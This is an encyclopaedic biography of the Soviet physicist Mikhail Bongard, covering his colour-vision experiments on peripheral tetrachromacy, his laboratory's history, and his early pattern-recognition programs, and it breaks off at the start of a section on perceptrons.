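# Mikhail Bongard: from colour vision to machine pattern recognition

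## Physics degree, factory work and Nyberg's laboratory, 1924–1963

Mikhail Moiseevich Bongard (26 November 1924 – 5 August 1971) was a Soviet physicist who worked in Moscow on colour vision and then on pattern recognition, the assigning of objects to classes. He was among the first people in the Soviet Union to write programs that learn to do this from examples. Outside Russia he is known mainly for the Bongard problems, a hundred visual puzzles in the appendix to his 1967 book. Each puzzle has six drawings on each side, and the solver must state the rule that separates the two sides.

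### War, degree and the balalaika factory

Most of what is known about Bongard's early life comes from colleagues who wrote it down decades later, and the dates are unreliable. The mathematician Ilya Losev, who attended Bongard's lectures in 1967, recalled in the Russian science newspaper trv-science.ru (2024) that his father and Bongard were students together at Sverdlovsk University in the Urals in 1941/42. Bongard turned seventeen in November 1941. Efim Liberman, later a biophysicist, was also a student there. A photograph printed with the memoir shows Liberman and Bongard outside Moscow University as winners of a mathematics olympiad.

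Oleg Orlov, a zoologist who worked in the same laboratory, writes in a memoir for trv-science.ru (2024) that Bongard served at the front during the war, but gives no dates, unit or rank. More is recorded about Liberman. According to the encyclopaedia article *Efim Liberman*, he fought from 1943 as assistant commander of a rifle platoon, was seriously wounded, and took his physics degree at Moscow State University in 1949. Foundalis, in *Mikhail Moiseevich Bongard*, dates Bongard's degree from the same department to the early 1950s. Orlov writes that he graduated with honours in the physics of oscillations and found himself without work in 1952. That is about ten years after Sverdlovsk, a longer gap than the war can explain. Orlov also mentions that Bongard overcame tuberculosis, which may explain part of the delay, but does not say when he was ill. The sources do not date Bongard's entry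 to the Moscow faculty or his doctorate in technical sciences.

Mikhail Smirnov (1921–2008), who became his closest collaborator, also graduated from Moscow State University, and presumably the two met there. The Soviet state assigned graduates their first jobs. Galina Rozhkova and Andrei Sobolevski (2015), in *Scientific Activity of Alfred Yarbus*, report that one of the two physicists went to a lamp plant and the other to a factory that made balalaikas, the three-stringed Russian folk instrument, but do not say which man went where. According to Orlov's memoir, Bongard went to the balalaika factory, which was in the village of Shikhovo, near the university's biological station at Zvenigorod. Orlov presents the memoir as notes for a film script and exaggerates for fun, but he is unlikely to have invented a detail as specific as the village, and his version fits the other account.

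The two sources differ more over the reason for the postings. Rozhkova and Sobolevski tell a funny story in which the managers find no use for their new physicists, who then quit. Orlov attributes an honours graduate in oscillations ending up at a factory that made balalaikas to the "fifth point", the nationality line in Soviet personnel forms. This line identified Jews, and many of them lost their jobs because of it in those years. He recalls that many lost their places on secret projects in 1952.

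After the factory, Bongard became a lecturer at the Moscow Planetarium, where several of his fellow lecturers were working for the same reason. They played a game in which one of them shuffled the slides while his partner spoke, and the speaker had to carry on so smoothly that nobody in the hall noticed. Orlov thinks this is where Bongard picked up the speed in argument that later impressed his colleagues and sometimes wore them out.

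### Nyberg's condition

Bongard, a physicist trained in oscillations, began studying eyes because he wanted to know how people think. Losev quotes the preface to a 1975 memorial volume, in which the editors, who were Bongard's colleagues, dated this ambition to almost a quarter of a century earlier, or about 1951, close to his graduation. The whole brain was hopelessly complicated, so he started with a small part of it. The retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, is in origin a piece of the brain that has moved to the edge of the body, and people in the laboratory repeated this like a motto. The retina was also practical to study, because an experimenter can measure exactly what light enters an eye and can ask a human subject what he sees. Looking back, Orlov thinks that the motto greatly overstated what studying the retina could reveal about the brain, and that nobody gave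 this much thought at the time.

Bongard joined the Laboratory for Biophysics of Vision at the Institute of Biophysics of the Academy of Sciences. The laboratory already existed in 1951 under G. K. Gurtovoy, who soon left. Nikolay Nyberg (1899–1967), a mathematician who studied colour, directed it from 1954 until his death. His best-known work concerns the colour solid. When each colour is represented as a point in three-dimensional space, the colour solid is the region containing all the possible colours of surfaces under a given light. The German scientist R. Luther introduced the idea in 1927. Nyberg worked out the solid's shape and boundaries, and it is now named after both men.

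Rozhkova and Sobolevski write that Nyberg agreed to head the laboratory only if it hired more researchers with a background in physics and mathematics, and that Bongard and Smirnov got their jobs as a result. They give no year, but it must have been between 1954, when Nyberg was appointed, and 1956, when, according to *Bongard and Smirnov on the tetrachromacy of extra-foveal vision*, the two men reported a result on colour vision outside the centre of the retina. Elena Maksimova, a biologist who arrived as a student in 1960, remembers the pair as largely the laboratory's organisers. It was running before they came, so that cannot be strictly right, but it probably reflects how things looked to a newcomer years later.

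### Five small rooms

In 1960 Nyberg's laboratory occupied five small rooms on the top floor of the Institute of State and Law, at 10 Frunze Street in central Moscow. Maksimova writes that it had a tiny darkroom, two typewriters (one Russian, one with Latin letters), a lathe and a drilling machine. The staff built most of their instruments themselves.

The laboratory's members came from very different fields. Alfred Yarbus, a physicist by training, recorded eye movements by attaching a small suction cap to the eyeball, and his book on the subject made him the best-known member of the group abroad. Georgy Mazokhin-Porshnyakov, an entomologist, studied the vision of bees and other insects and published 230 papers. Alexey Byzov, who joined in 1957, recorded electrical signals from single cells of the retina. Orlov credits Bongard with bringing Byzov into the laboratory and with the idea for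 one of his early projects. That project traced the separate components of the frog retina's electrical response to the layers that produce them, much as an engineer would try to understand a circuit by finding out what its parts do. Bongard used to tell people who claimed to understand something to build a circuit for it.

The laboratory also included a physiologist, a tissue specialist, the electronic engineer Konstantin Golubtsov and the mechanic Vyacheslav Drozdov. By 1960 it had also gained three postgraduates from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, Vadim Maksimov, Alexander Petrov and Igor Zenkin, and a young mathematician, Vaintsvaig. Maksimov and Vaintsvaig became Bongard's collaborators on pattern recognition, so Nyberg's insistence on physicists and mathematicians shaped that work as well as the colour research he knew best.

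Everybody had to attend the colloquium every Thursday at half past two. Neither the talks nor the discussion had a time limit. Colleagues proposed new experiments and reviewed each paper before it went to a journal. Maksimova remembers the arguments as fierce but competent, and Bongard as a man who could explain the most complicated things clearly. But Orlov, in what he admits is a caricature, describes Bongard asking a roomful of biologists what two times two makes, while they search in panic for the hidden meaning. He also recalls the relief when one seminar took place without Bongard. Both Maksimova and Orlov were biologists who admired Bongard, and their accounts are compatible.

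Nyberg disliked loud arguments. When he felt Bongard was wrong but could not out-argue him, he went to his own room, wrote out his counterarguments and pushed the paper under Bongard's door. He did sometimes lose his temper, and once he slapped the table and drove a drawing pin into his palm.

### Cybernetics becomes respectable

From 1957 on, by Orlov's dating, they argued most about whether anyone could build a machine that thinks. A few years earlier this would have been a risky subject. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, took its name from a 1948 book by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener. In the early 1950s Soviet ideologists attacked it for reducing human thought to mechanism and for coming from the capitalist West. The 1954 edition of the official *Short Philosophical Dictionary* called it a reactionary pseudoscience. But the country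 needed computers, above all for weapons and rocketry, and the people who built and used them had influence. In 1955 the main Soviet philosophy journal printed a defence of cybernetics by the mathematicians Sergei Sobolev and Aleksei Lyapunov and the military computing engineer Anatoly Kitov. In 1959 the Academy of Sciences set up a council on cybernetics under Axel Berg, an admiral and radio engineer, and in 1961 the Communist Party's new programme listed cybernetics among the fields to develop. By then the word covered most Soviet research on computing and machine intelligence.

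This mattered a good deal to a physicist in a biology institute. If the same theory covers signal processing in nerves and machines, a program that learns can legitimately model something in the brain, and a vision laboratory has grounds to ask for computer time. Under the earlier doctrine, that request would have looked like the error the dictionary condemned. Foundalis dates Bongard's first use of computers to 1958. Maksimova recalls that Alexander Kronrod, who ran a laboratory at the Institute of Theoretical and Experimental Physics, let the group work at night on the M-2 and later the M-20, valve computers that filled two floors of a mansion. Each person got fifteen minutes and spent a day or two preparing for each session, because an unforeseen error could halt the machine and waste the turn. She credits Kronrod and does not mention the politics, so the link with the official change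 is an inference from the timing.

Nyberg was not persuaded. He held that a machine contains only what its engineer and programmer have put there. They may have put some of it in without noticing, and when it shows up later the machine seems to act on its own, but he considered this an illusion caused by their incomplete knowledge of what they had built. Bongard answered that nobody can forbid a pupil to become cleverer than his teacher. He argued that a program that can find laws and has access to the outside world will acquire knowledge that its author never had and so could not have put in by accident.

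The disagreement between Bongard and Nyberg depended on whether what a program learns from data counts as something its author put in. Bongard began writing learning programs with Smirnov to show that it does not. When the programs worked, Nyberg changed his argument. He now said that human thinking rests on so much knowledge about the world and its history that loading it into a machine would take an effectively infinite time. Smirnov, though he sided with Bongard, prepared Nyberg's paper on the question for print after Nyberg's death. Orlov, who found both men convincing, thinks Nyberg's second argument was sound for the computers of the day, but adds that the knowledge stored in present machines comes close to what Nyberg demanded.

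### The move of 1963

In 1963 the laboratory left the Institute of Biophysics for the new Institute for Information Transmission Problems. Rozhkova and Sobolevski attribute the move to a radical reorganisation of Moscow's scientific institutions, meant to create new research institutes outside the city. Orlov, a member of the laboratory, says that the Institute of Biophysics began moving in 1962 to Pushchino, a new science town on the Oka river. Nobody in the laboratory meant to go, so the group faced break-up. One possibility was Zelenograd, a centre of applied and largely military electronics, where Bongard's contacts among computer people might have helped. Another was a transfer through Lyapunov, who would have wanted to choose individual members. As far as Orlov knows, Nyberg appealed to Andrei Kolmogorov, the leading Soviet mathematician and a friend from his schooldays, who put him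 in touch with Alexander Kharkevich, the new institute's director. Kharkevich took the whole laboratory at once, without interviewing its members.

The accounts fit together well enough, since the reorganisation explains why the laboratory had to leave its old institute and Kolmogorov's help explains how it found a new one. Orlov is the only source for Kolmogorov's role, and he doubts that Kharkevich acted simply to oblige Kolmogorov. Kharkevich, a specialist in communication theory, wanted an institute that would study the transmission of information everywhere, including in telephone networks, genes and the senses, and a vision laboratory suited that plan. The rescue also depended on the new standing of cybernetics. Pospelov and Fet (1998), in *Essays on the History of Computer Science in Russia*, count Kolmogorov and Lyapunov, along with Berg, among the leading scientists of early Soviet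 cybernetics, and Nyberg's laboratory had turned to two of the three.

The new premises were a basement under a block of flats in Ochakovo, then a suburb, three stops down the line from Moscow's Kiev Station. The basement measured 300 square metres, so each group at last had its own room, and there were also workshops, a room for animals and a hall for seminars and table tennis. The drains were bad and sewage flooded the basement regularly. Mould grew, and a fungus ate the floor. The staff cleaned up after each flood, and the laboratory stayed there for forty years.

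Contact with science abroad was harder to restore. Rozhkova and Sobolevski describe the conditions under which Yarbus worked, and nothing suggests that Bongard's were better. Most foreign books and journals were available only in Moscow's three largest libraries, where a reader might queue for two or three hours to get in. Officials restricted most Western psychology as "bourgeois"; biology was somewhat easier to find. Because Byzov sat on the editorial board of *Vision Research*, the main international journal in its field, the laboratory obtained a full set, but only from 1975, four years after Bongard's death.

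Foreign travel was almost impossible because nobody in the laboratory belonged to the Communist Party. Yarbus could not accept invitations from abroad, and many never reached him. Publishing in a foreign journal required a certificate, signed by several experts, that the paper contained nothing that needed protection. Rozhkova and Sobolevski remark that this was close to certifying that the paper contained nothing new. Yarbus sent all his papers to Russian journals, which allowed only a few pages each. Bongard and Smirnov also published mostly at home, though a paper on their colour experiments reached a symposium in London in 1957.

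## Experiments on colour vision, 1955–1965

In 1955 Bongard published a short paper, *Colorimetry in Animals*, describing a method for counting the types of light receptor an animal uses to see colour. The method did not require training the animal. Over the next two years he and Smirnov applied it to people. They concluded that human colour vision outside the centre of the retina has four dimensions, one more than in textbook accounts.

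### How a colour match counts receptors

Two lights with quite different spectra can look identical, and such a pair is called a colour match. Matches occur because a receptor cell responds in the same way to every photon (particle of light) it absorbs, whatever the wavelength. The cell absorbs some wavelengths more readily than others, so a weak light that it absorbs well can have the same effect as a strong light that it absorbs badly.

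Suppose that an eye has *n* types of receptor, and that an observer tries to imitate a test light of wavelength λ by mixing *m* adjustable lights, known as primaries, with wavelengths λ₁ to λₘ. Let Sᵢ(λ) be the sensitivity of receptor type *i* at wavelength λ, and let a₁ to aₘ be the intensities of the primaries. The mixture has the same effect as one unit of the test light when every type of receptor responds equally to both:

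a₁Sᵢ(λ₁) + a₂Sᵢ(λ₂) + … + aₘSᵢ(λₘ) = Sᵢ(λ), for every *i* from 1 to *n*

This gives *n* equations with *m* unknowns. If there are fewer primaries than receptor types, then for most test lights no setting satisfies all the equations. If the numbers are equal, there is exactly one solution, provided that no primary has the same effect as a mixture of the others. If the solution gives a primary a negative intensity, the observer has to add that primary to the test light instead. So the smallest number of primaries that can match any test light is the number of receptor types at work. *The Method of Silent Substitution for Examining Melanopsin Contributions to Pupil Control* applies the same rule to ordinary daylight vision, where people need three primaries because three types of cone take part and rods, the receptors for dim light, do not.

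Counting receptor types by the number of primaries an observer needs can give too low a number, because nerve cells behind the receptors combine their signals before the observer reports what he sees. Two lights may therefore look the same even though the receptors respond to them differently, and the observer then needs fewer primaries. Much of the later argument about Bongard and Smirnov's result concerns this problem.

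### Replacement colorimetry

In an ordinary colorimeter, the observer sees a field split in two, one half lit by the test light and the other by a mixture, and adjusts the mixture until the border disappears. Bongard put both lights in the same place, one after the other, with no dark interval between them. If the switch has no effect, the lights match. He called this method replacement colorimetry, and it later became known as silent substitution.

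Bongard built his colorimeter around a monochromator, an instrument that spreads light into a spectrum, with slits to select narrow bands of wavelengths. The apparatus also contained polarisers. An experimenter can turn one polariser in front of another to dim a light smoothly without changing its wavelength, or turn a single polariser to switch between two beams polarised at right angles to each other.

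The great advantage of replacement is that the subject does not have to report what they see. When the light falling on the retina changes, the eye produces a small electrical response, the electroretinogram. An experimenter can record this from an isolated eye, swap the lights and adjust the mixture until the swap produces no response. The same method works with nerve impulses or the activity of a single retinal cell. A divided field would be useless for a single cell, which may receive light from only one half.

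Replacement also helps in experiments on people, because the two halves of a divided field fall on different patches of retina, which may not contain the same mix of receptors. With replacement, both lights fall on the same receptors. The method helps most away from the centre of the retina, where vision is too blurred to judge a fine border and steady patches of light tend to fade from view.

Experimenters had swapped lights before Bongard, as in flicker photometry, where an observer watches two rapidly alternating lights and adjusts one until the flicker is least. This makes the lights equal in brightness, a single quantity. Marina Danilova and John Mollon published an English translation of the 1956 paper with a commentary, *Bongard and Smirnov on the tetrachromacy of extra-foveal vision*. They credit Bongard with using silent substitution to establish the number of dimensions of colour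 vision. He also used it to derive colour-matching functions, curves showing how much of each primary is needed to match each wavelength, and could obtain them for a whole animal or a single nerve channel.

Unlike Bongard, most researchers who use silent substitution today assume the receptors' sensitivities, calculate which pairs of lights should leave some receptors undisturbed, and then study the others. *PySilSub* describes software that does these calculations with standard sensitivity curves for observers aged 20 to 80 and for fields from 1 to 10 degrees across. Its developers note that published studies have assumed quite different curves. Bongard did not need to assume any, because he could identify matches by the absence of a response and work back from them to the receptors' sensitivities.

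His colleagues applied the method to other species. Mazokhin-Porshnyakov used it on dragonflies in 1959 and in 1962 showed that bumblebees have three-dimensional colour vision. In 1961 Orlov and Byzov studied cephalopods, the group that includes squid and octopus. In 1964 Orlov and Maksimova applied the method to lizards and turtles, whose cones contain coloured oil droplets that filter the light before it reaches the visual pigment. One type of instrument served for all these animals and for people, which was efficient for a laboratory in five small rooms.

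### The fourth receptor

Bongard and Smirnov's 1956 paper, *The Four-Dimensionality of Human Colour Space*, begins with a simple colour match. An observer mixed red light of 640 nanometres with green light of 550 nanometres to imitate orange-yellow light of 590 nanometres. Short-wavelength cones hardly respond to any of these lights, so only two types of cone are involved and two primaries should be enough. In the fovea, the small central area of the retina used for sharp vision, the observer could indeed find a mixture that replaced the 590-nanometre light without any visible change.

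When the same lights fell 10 to 20 degrees from the centre, the observer noticed the swap. Adding a third primary made the swap invisible again. By the counting rule, a third type of receptor was therefore responding to this part of the spectrum, and it could not be the short-wavelength cone.

Rods were the obvious candidate. There are none at the centre of the fovea, but many in the retina around it, the periphery. They are also far more sensitive to green light than to orange or red. According to present-day sensitivity curves, a mixture of red and green light that has the same effect on the cones as the 590-nanometre light excites the rods more than twice as strongly.

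The equation for a match provides a stricter test of whether rods take part. If they do, their sensitivity at every test wavelength must equal the sum of their sensitivities at the primaries, each multiplied by the measured amount of that primary. Bongard and Smirnov measured matching curves with primaries at 538, 592 and 640 nanometres, and the curves indicated that rods took part.

At shorter wavelengths the third type of cone also responds. Peripheral vision therefore needs four primaries to match test lights across the whole spectrum, which makes it tetrachromatic.

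The authors themselves qualified this claim. An observer needed only three primaries to match steady lights in peripheral vision, but he saw a brief change when one matching light replaced the other. With four primaries, he saw no change.

Four-primary matches were also more robust. As Danilova and Mollon report, they survived changes in the level of light and in chromatic adaptation, the eye's adjustment to light of a particular colour. Three-primary matches did not. A little algebra shows why this is good evidence. Suppose that the nerve cells behind the receptors pass on only three signals, each of them a weighted sum of the four receptor responses:

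cₖ = wₖ₁r₁ + wₖ₂r₂ + wₖ₃r₃ + wₖ₄r₄, for *k* = 1, 2, 3

Here r₁ to r₄ are the responses of the four types of receptor, and the *w*s are the weights. Three primaries can make all three sums equal for two lights even if the four responses differ, but the sums become unequal when adaptation changes the weights. Four primaries can make all four responses equal, so the sums stay equal when the weights change.

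The same scheme probably explains the brief change during a swap. Rods react more slowly than cones, so if a difference in the rods' response had been cancelling a difference in the cones', the two would not cancel for a moment after the swap, and the observer would notice.

### Reception in the West

Western specialists learned of the result in September 1957 at *Visual Problems of Colour*, a symposium at the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington. Bongard and Smirnov, who could not travel freely, did not attend. Their paper had a third author, Liselotte Friedrich, who contributed her own measurements.

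F. J. J. Clarke, a British specialist in peripheral colour matching, objected to Bongard and Smirnov's claim. The disagreement was partly about what counts as a match. If two lights match when steady patches of them look the same, then three primaries are enough in the periphery, and peripheral vision can reasonably be called trichromatic. Bongard and Smirnov used a stricter standard, that the eye must not react at all when one light replaces the other. Their standard seems better for counting receptors, because a visible change proves that some receptors respond differently to the two lights. It is less useful for determining how many dimensions of colour a person experiences.

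Giles Brindley, a British physiologist of vision, saw a demonstration in Moscow in 1969 and later described it. Clarke eventually accepted the finding, and in 1976 he and P. W. Trezona confirmed it.

D. A. Palmer reported a contrary result in 1981. If light A matches B and light C matches D, and each match makes the responses of all the receptors equal, then A and C together should match B and D together, because each receptor adds up the light it absorbs. Palmer found that matches with four primaries broke this rule, called additivity. The original claim could be defended by supposing that his matches equated only how the lights looked, but someone would then have to explain why four primaries did not equate the receptors' responses as well. It could also be defended by supposing a fifth type of receptor.

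Biologists have since found a possible fifth type of receptor. Around the year 2000, they discovered that a few of the retina's ganglion cells, which send its signals to the brain, are sensitive to light. These cells contain a pigment called melanopsin and help to control the pupil and the body clock. Like rods, they are missing from the centre of the fovea, and melanopsin absorbs best at wavelengths only slightly shorter than rods do, so the two could easily be confused in matching curves measured in the 1950s.

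The best evidence for melanopsin comes from later experiments in which healthy people detected faint changes in light made from four primaries. The lights were bright enough to saturate the rods, which could then no longer signal a change. Three pigments explained the results in the fovea, but the results in the periphery required a fourth, which the experimenters thought was most likely melanopsin. This shows that a fourth pigment can affect what people see in bright light, but not that Bongard and Smirnov had found melanopsin. The changes their observers noticed were brief, and melanopsin cells respond slowly, which favours the rods as the explanation.

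An experiment to separate the two would have to control all five types of receptor, which by the counting rule takes at least five primaries. Bongard and Smirnov had no reason to try this, since nobody knew of a fifth type.

Recent writers still cite the 1956 paper, though not always accurately. Bongard and Smirnov attributed the fourth signal to rods, and their observers saw the difference it made. Newall (2025), in *What is it like to be a tetrachromat?*, instead credits the paper with discovering a fourth kind of cone in the periphery, most sensitive at about 538 nanometres, that seems to add nothing to conscious colour vision. In the paper, 538 nanometres was the wavelength of one of the primaries.

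Danilova and Mollon suggest a more useful comparison, with women who carry a gene for an altered cone pigment and so have four types of cone. Many of these women can match any colour with three primaries, but their matches fail when the eye adapts to a coloured light. They are "weak" tetrachromats, meaning that they have four types of receptor but apparently see only three dimensions of colour. By this comparison, almost everybody is a weak tetrachromat in peripheral vision.

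### Single fibres and single cones

In 1957 Bongard and Smirnov applied the replacement method to single fibres of the frog's optic nerve, each of which carries the output of one ganglion cell. They wanted to find the sensitivity curves of the receptors that feed each fibre. As with a whole eye, if one primary can replace any test light without causing a response, the fibre receives signals from one type of receptor, and if two primaries are needed, it receives signals from at least two types. They found that a single fibre can carry information from more than one type of receptor.

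They also tried to work out how the cones are arranged in the human fovea, which nobody could observe directly at the time. They measured the finest grating of stripes that people could make out in red light and in green light. If red-sensitive and green-sensitive cones are separate cells, each kind makes up only part of the cone mosaic, so a grating visible to only one kind should be harder to resolve. But people resolved red and green gratings equally well, and about as finely as the spacing of all the cones together would allow. This suggested that every cone contains both a red and a green receptor.

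The hypothesis was wrong, though the measurement may well have been sound. In 1992 Mollon and James Bowmaker measured light absorption in 183 cones from a rhesus monkey's fovea and found separate types scattered at random. In 1999 Austin Roorda and David Williams published the first images of the three types in living human eyes. The mistake was probably to assume that a red or green light affects only one type of cone. The two types' sensitivities overlap so much that both help to resolve a grating of either colour.

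Smirnov had a small part in this correction. In 1961 he published a method for measuring the optical defects of an individual eye at dozens of points across the pupil, and calculated the contact lens that would cancel them. According to *Scientific Activity of Alfred Yarbus*, this work later became a basis of adaptive optics, which corrects such defects with a deformable mirror. Roorda and Williams used adaptive optics to see the cones.

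### Roza Kuleshova's fingers

The last of Bongard and Smirnov's experiments on vision in this period concerned Roza Kuleshova, a woman from Nizhny Tagil, an industrial town in the Urals. In October 1962 a local newspaper reported that she could read and recognise colours with her fingertips, and the story soon spread abroad. According to TIME, Kuleshova described white as smooth, red as coarse-grained and blue as wavy. To rule out texture, neurologists shone red light on a light green book, which supposedly made it look blue, and she called it blue. The reported colour change is hard to believe, since adding red light to green should shift it towards yellow.

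Specialists in colour vision could at least test the case. If skin contained light receptors, an experimenter could in principle count them by the same method used for the eye. Nyberg wrote about finger vision in the popular science magazine *Priroda* in 1963 and 1964. Bongard and Smirnov tested Kuleshova and published their paper in the journal *Biofizika* in 1965.

The main objection to such feats came from the American writer Martin Gardner, who argued in *Science* in 1966 that the subjects were peeking down the sides of their noses under badly fitting blindfolds. Irwin's *Dermo-Optical Perception*, an article in a psychical research society's encyclopaedia, is more sympathetic. It cites later experiments in which some people did better than chance even with their heads inside a box, as well as experiments that found no effect. One ordinary explanation is that coloured surfaces can give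 off different amounts of heat as infrared radiation, which fingers may detect. According to WNYC's *Skin Vision in the Soviet Union*, scientific interest faded after the 1960s.

Bongard and Smirnov's own conclusions are harder to establish. Irwin, citing only a popular book about psychic research, mentions tests of Kuleshova at the Institute of Biophysics in Moscow but gives no result. Rozhkova and Sobolevski give none either. They count the study among Smirnov's interests in the paranormal, which included thought transmission, and say that Bongard could not resist joining in. The 1965 paper's title puts Kuleshova's skin "vision" in quotation marks, but this does not show that Bongard and Smirnov doubted the ability, because Soviet authors who believed in it did the same.

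## Learning programs and the 1967 book on recognition

Bongard published papers on his recognition programs in 1961 and 1962. The best-known program had to distinguish tables of numbers by their underlying arithmetic rules. The task was unusual for a vision laboratory, but it suited the quarrel with Nyberg because Bongard could withhold the rules from the program and test whether it could distinguish the tables without them.

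### Twenty-four rows of numbers

Sochivko (1966) describes the program in *Pattern Recognition by Means of Computing Machines*, a survey of Soviet work in the field. Bongard showed the machine several tables, each with 24 rows of three numbers, A, B and C. Within a table, C followed from A and B by the same arithmetical rule, and different tables followed different rules. He then gave the machine a new table that followed one of the old rules but contained different numbers. The machine had to pick out the old table with the same rule, which it could not do by remembering the old numbers.

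The program did not contain the rules, but it did contain some building blocks. These were several functions of A, B and C and three tests of a function's value: whether it is a whole number, whether it is positive, and how its absolute value compares with one. From these the program made features, properties that it could compute for any table, as follows:

1. It calculated a function for one row and applied a test, which gave a yes or a no.
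2. It combined two such answers with a logical operation, such as "both" or "either".
3. It gave the table a 1 if the combination held in every row, and otherwise a 0.
4. It kept the feature if about half of the training tables got a 1 and if the previous feature had not already split the tables in the same way.

Each table got a code of ones and zeros, one digit for each feature kept. The program computed the new table's code and chose the old table whose code differed from it in the fewest digits.

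A small invented example shows how this can work. Suppose that A and B are whole numbers greater than one, chosen at random, and that there are four training tables. Two features, each using a single test, are enough to separate them:

| Rule | C/A greater than 1 in absolute value in every row | (C − A)/B a whole number in every row | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = A + B | yes | yes | 11 |
| C = A − B | no | yes | 01 |
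| C = A × B | yes | no | 10 |
| C = A ÷ B | no | no | 00 |

A new table of products might have rows such as 7, 4, 28. Here C/A is 4, which passes, but (C − A)/B is 5.25, which fails. The code is 10, and the program correctly picks the multiplication table without having to write down the formula.

The preference for even splits makes sense because a feature shared by all the tables can't distinguish between them, while one shared by half of them halves the number of candidates. Telling eight tables apart therefore takes at least three features. Using more is safer, since a feature can give a misleading digit by chance. A condition that holds in 95% of rows will hold in all 24 rows of a table about 29% of the time, so two tables with the same rule may well get different digits. Choosing the nearest code instead of requiring an identical one allows for a few such mismatches.

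Sochivko calls the results very interesting but gives no error rate. Bongard supplied the functions and the tests, as Nyberg could have objected, but he did not supply the features the program ended up using, because these depended on the tables it was shown. This supports a modest version of Bongard's claim that a program can acquire knowledge its author did not give it.

Bongard's results also prompted some medical work. V. L. Brailovsky built on them to devise a method for classifying objects described by a few discrete properties, and he later extended it to objects with many. With surgeons at the Vishnevsky Institute in Moscow, he used the extended method to predict whether burn patients would survive, from 20 facts recorded in the first 48 hours, such as age, burn area and blood tests. The program learned from 48 patients who had died and 48 who had recovered. It ran on the M-2, one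 of the computers that Bongard's group had used at night.

The program correctly predicted the outcome for 66 of 75 new patients, was wrong about five, and gave no answer for four. Always predicting recovery would have been right only for the 46 patients who recovered. The program's correct predictions included 23 of the 29 deaths.

### Braverman, Aizerman and the idea of closeness

Emmanuil Braverman and Mark Aizerman, at the Institute of Automation and Telemechanics in Moscow, were taking a different approach to the same problem. Braverman treated every object as a point in a space with one dimension for each measurement. He supposed that objects of the same class lie close together in this space, an assumption that became known as the compactness hypothesis. If it holds, a machine can learn by finding surfaces that separate the clusters.

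Aizerman, Braverman and Lev Rozonoer developed this into the method of potential functions. Each training example acts as the source of a "potential" that is greatest at the example itself and falls off with distance, much as the light from a lamp does. One suitable function of the distance ρ is

φ(ρ) = 1/(1 + αρ²)

where α sets how fast the potential falls. For a new object *s*, the machine averages the potentials from the M examples of each class:

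Φ(s) = [φ(ρ₁) + φ(ρ₂) + … + φ(ρ_M)]/M

It then assigns the object to the class with the highest average. In one experiment with handwritten digits on a grid of 6 by 10 points, a version of this method was right about 90% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

Bongard's number tables provide a case where the distance between rows is a poor guide to whether they follow the same rule. The row 2, 3, 5 follows the addition rule and the row 2, 3, 6 follows the multiplication rule, but the distance between them is only 1. Another addition row, 40, 50, 90, is more than 100 away from 2, 3, 5. With α = 1, the multiplication row contributes a potential of 0.5 at the point 2, 3, 5, while the row 40, 50, 90 contributes about 0.0001. A machine that compared rows in this way would classify them mainly by the size of the numbers.

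The two approaches are more similar than this suggests. Bongard's program also ended by finding the nearest example, but it measured distance between codes, and tables with the same rule tend to have similar codes. In effect, it built a space in which the compactness hypothesis was roughly true. Researchers who relied on closeness knew that the choice of space mattered, and some proposed transforming the measurements first. But they generally left the designer to find a suitable transformation, while Bongard wanted the program to find it.

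The potential-function method had its own advantage, a proper mathematical theory. Aizerman and his colleagues proved that their procedures reach a solution in a finite number of steps under stated conditions, and they extended the theory to classes that overlap. Sochivko reports nothing comparable for Bongard's program, which might never find a useful feature if its stock of functions and tests was poor.

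### Was Bongard the first?

By date of publication, Bongard was not strictly the first researcher in artificial intelligence in Russia, though some of his colleagues later called him that. L. L. Myasnikov published an article on the automatic recognition of speech sounds in 1943, before anyone in the country had a computer. Sochivko names Braverman as one of the first Soviet authors to ask how a machine could classify objects by features nobody had specified in advance. Braverman's article appeared in 1960, a year before Bongard's first.

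Bongard described recognition on a computer in print in 1961, a year before Braverman's report of his experiments with visual patterns appeared. In 1962, a volume on the biological side of cybernetics included papers by both Moscow groups. Bongard's began on page 184, immediately after Aizerman's.

By then many other researchers were already working on recognition. Viktor Glushkov's group in Kiev taught a computer to recognise squares, circles and other simple figures. In Leningrad, Vladimir Yakubovich's group worked on handwritten digits, profiles of faces and forged signatures. Vladimir Vapnik, Aleksandr Lerner and Alexey Chervonenkis, at the same institute as Aizerman, wrote a program that separated oil-bearing from water-bearing strata in boreholes. Sochivko tried to list everything published in Russian on the theory of recognition and found more than a hundred titles, two of them by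 Bongard.

The label "artificial intelligence" adds to the confusion, because Soviet researchers called such work cybernetics. The CIA, which used the American name in its 1964 survey of the Soviet work, dated the field's rapid growth there from 1956 and judged it about as advanced as in the United States. The agency relied mainly on published papers and may have overestimated the work, but its assessment still suggests that Bongard was not a lone pioneer. He was among the first, but his interest in programs that make their own features set him apart more than how early he started.

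### The argument about thinking machines

About a thousand specialists met in Moscow in June 1962 to discuss the philosophical problems of cybernetics. According to the CIA's survey, the question they debated most keenly was whether a machine can think, which Bongard and Nyberg also argued about. Pyotr Anokhin, a leading neurophysiologist, held that a machine can only solve problems set by people, using procedures that people have given it. This was roughly Nyberg's original position. Glushkov and the automation specialist A. A. Feldbaum replied that existing machines could already pose and solve other problems for themselves while working on a complicated one. Glushkov thought that a machine could become cleverer than one person or even a group, but not cleverer than human society as a whole.

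Participants also disagreed about how to tell whether a machine was conscious. Some argued that people judge each other's consciousness by behaviour, so a machine that responded to everything as a person does should also be judged conscious. Others thought that consciousness comes from work and social life, which machines lack. Kolmogorov, the mathematician who had reportedly helped to save Nyberg's laboratory, went furthest and said that a sufficiently complete model of a thinking being is itself a thinking being.

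Bongard answered Nyberg that a pupil can become cleverer than his teacher, which puts him on Glushkov's side, at least on what a machine can do. The evidence for this answer is Orlov's memoir, written decades later, not a published statement. Bongard's experiment with the number tables suggests that a machine can be judged in practice by how it handles cases its author did not supply, but it does not settle whether success would amount to thinking. No statement by Bongard about dangers from intelligent machines has turned up.

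### Perceptrons and shuffled pictures

For recognising pictures, the most famous learning machine of the time was the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt built at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in the United States. It had a grid of light-sensitive elements, a layer of units wired to the grid at random, and an output that added up the units' responses:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_Nφ_N(s)

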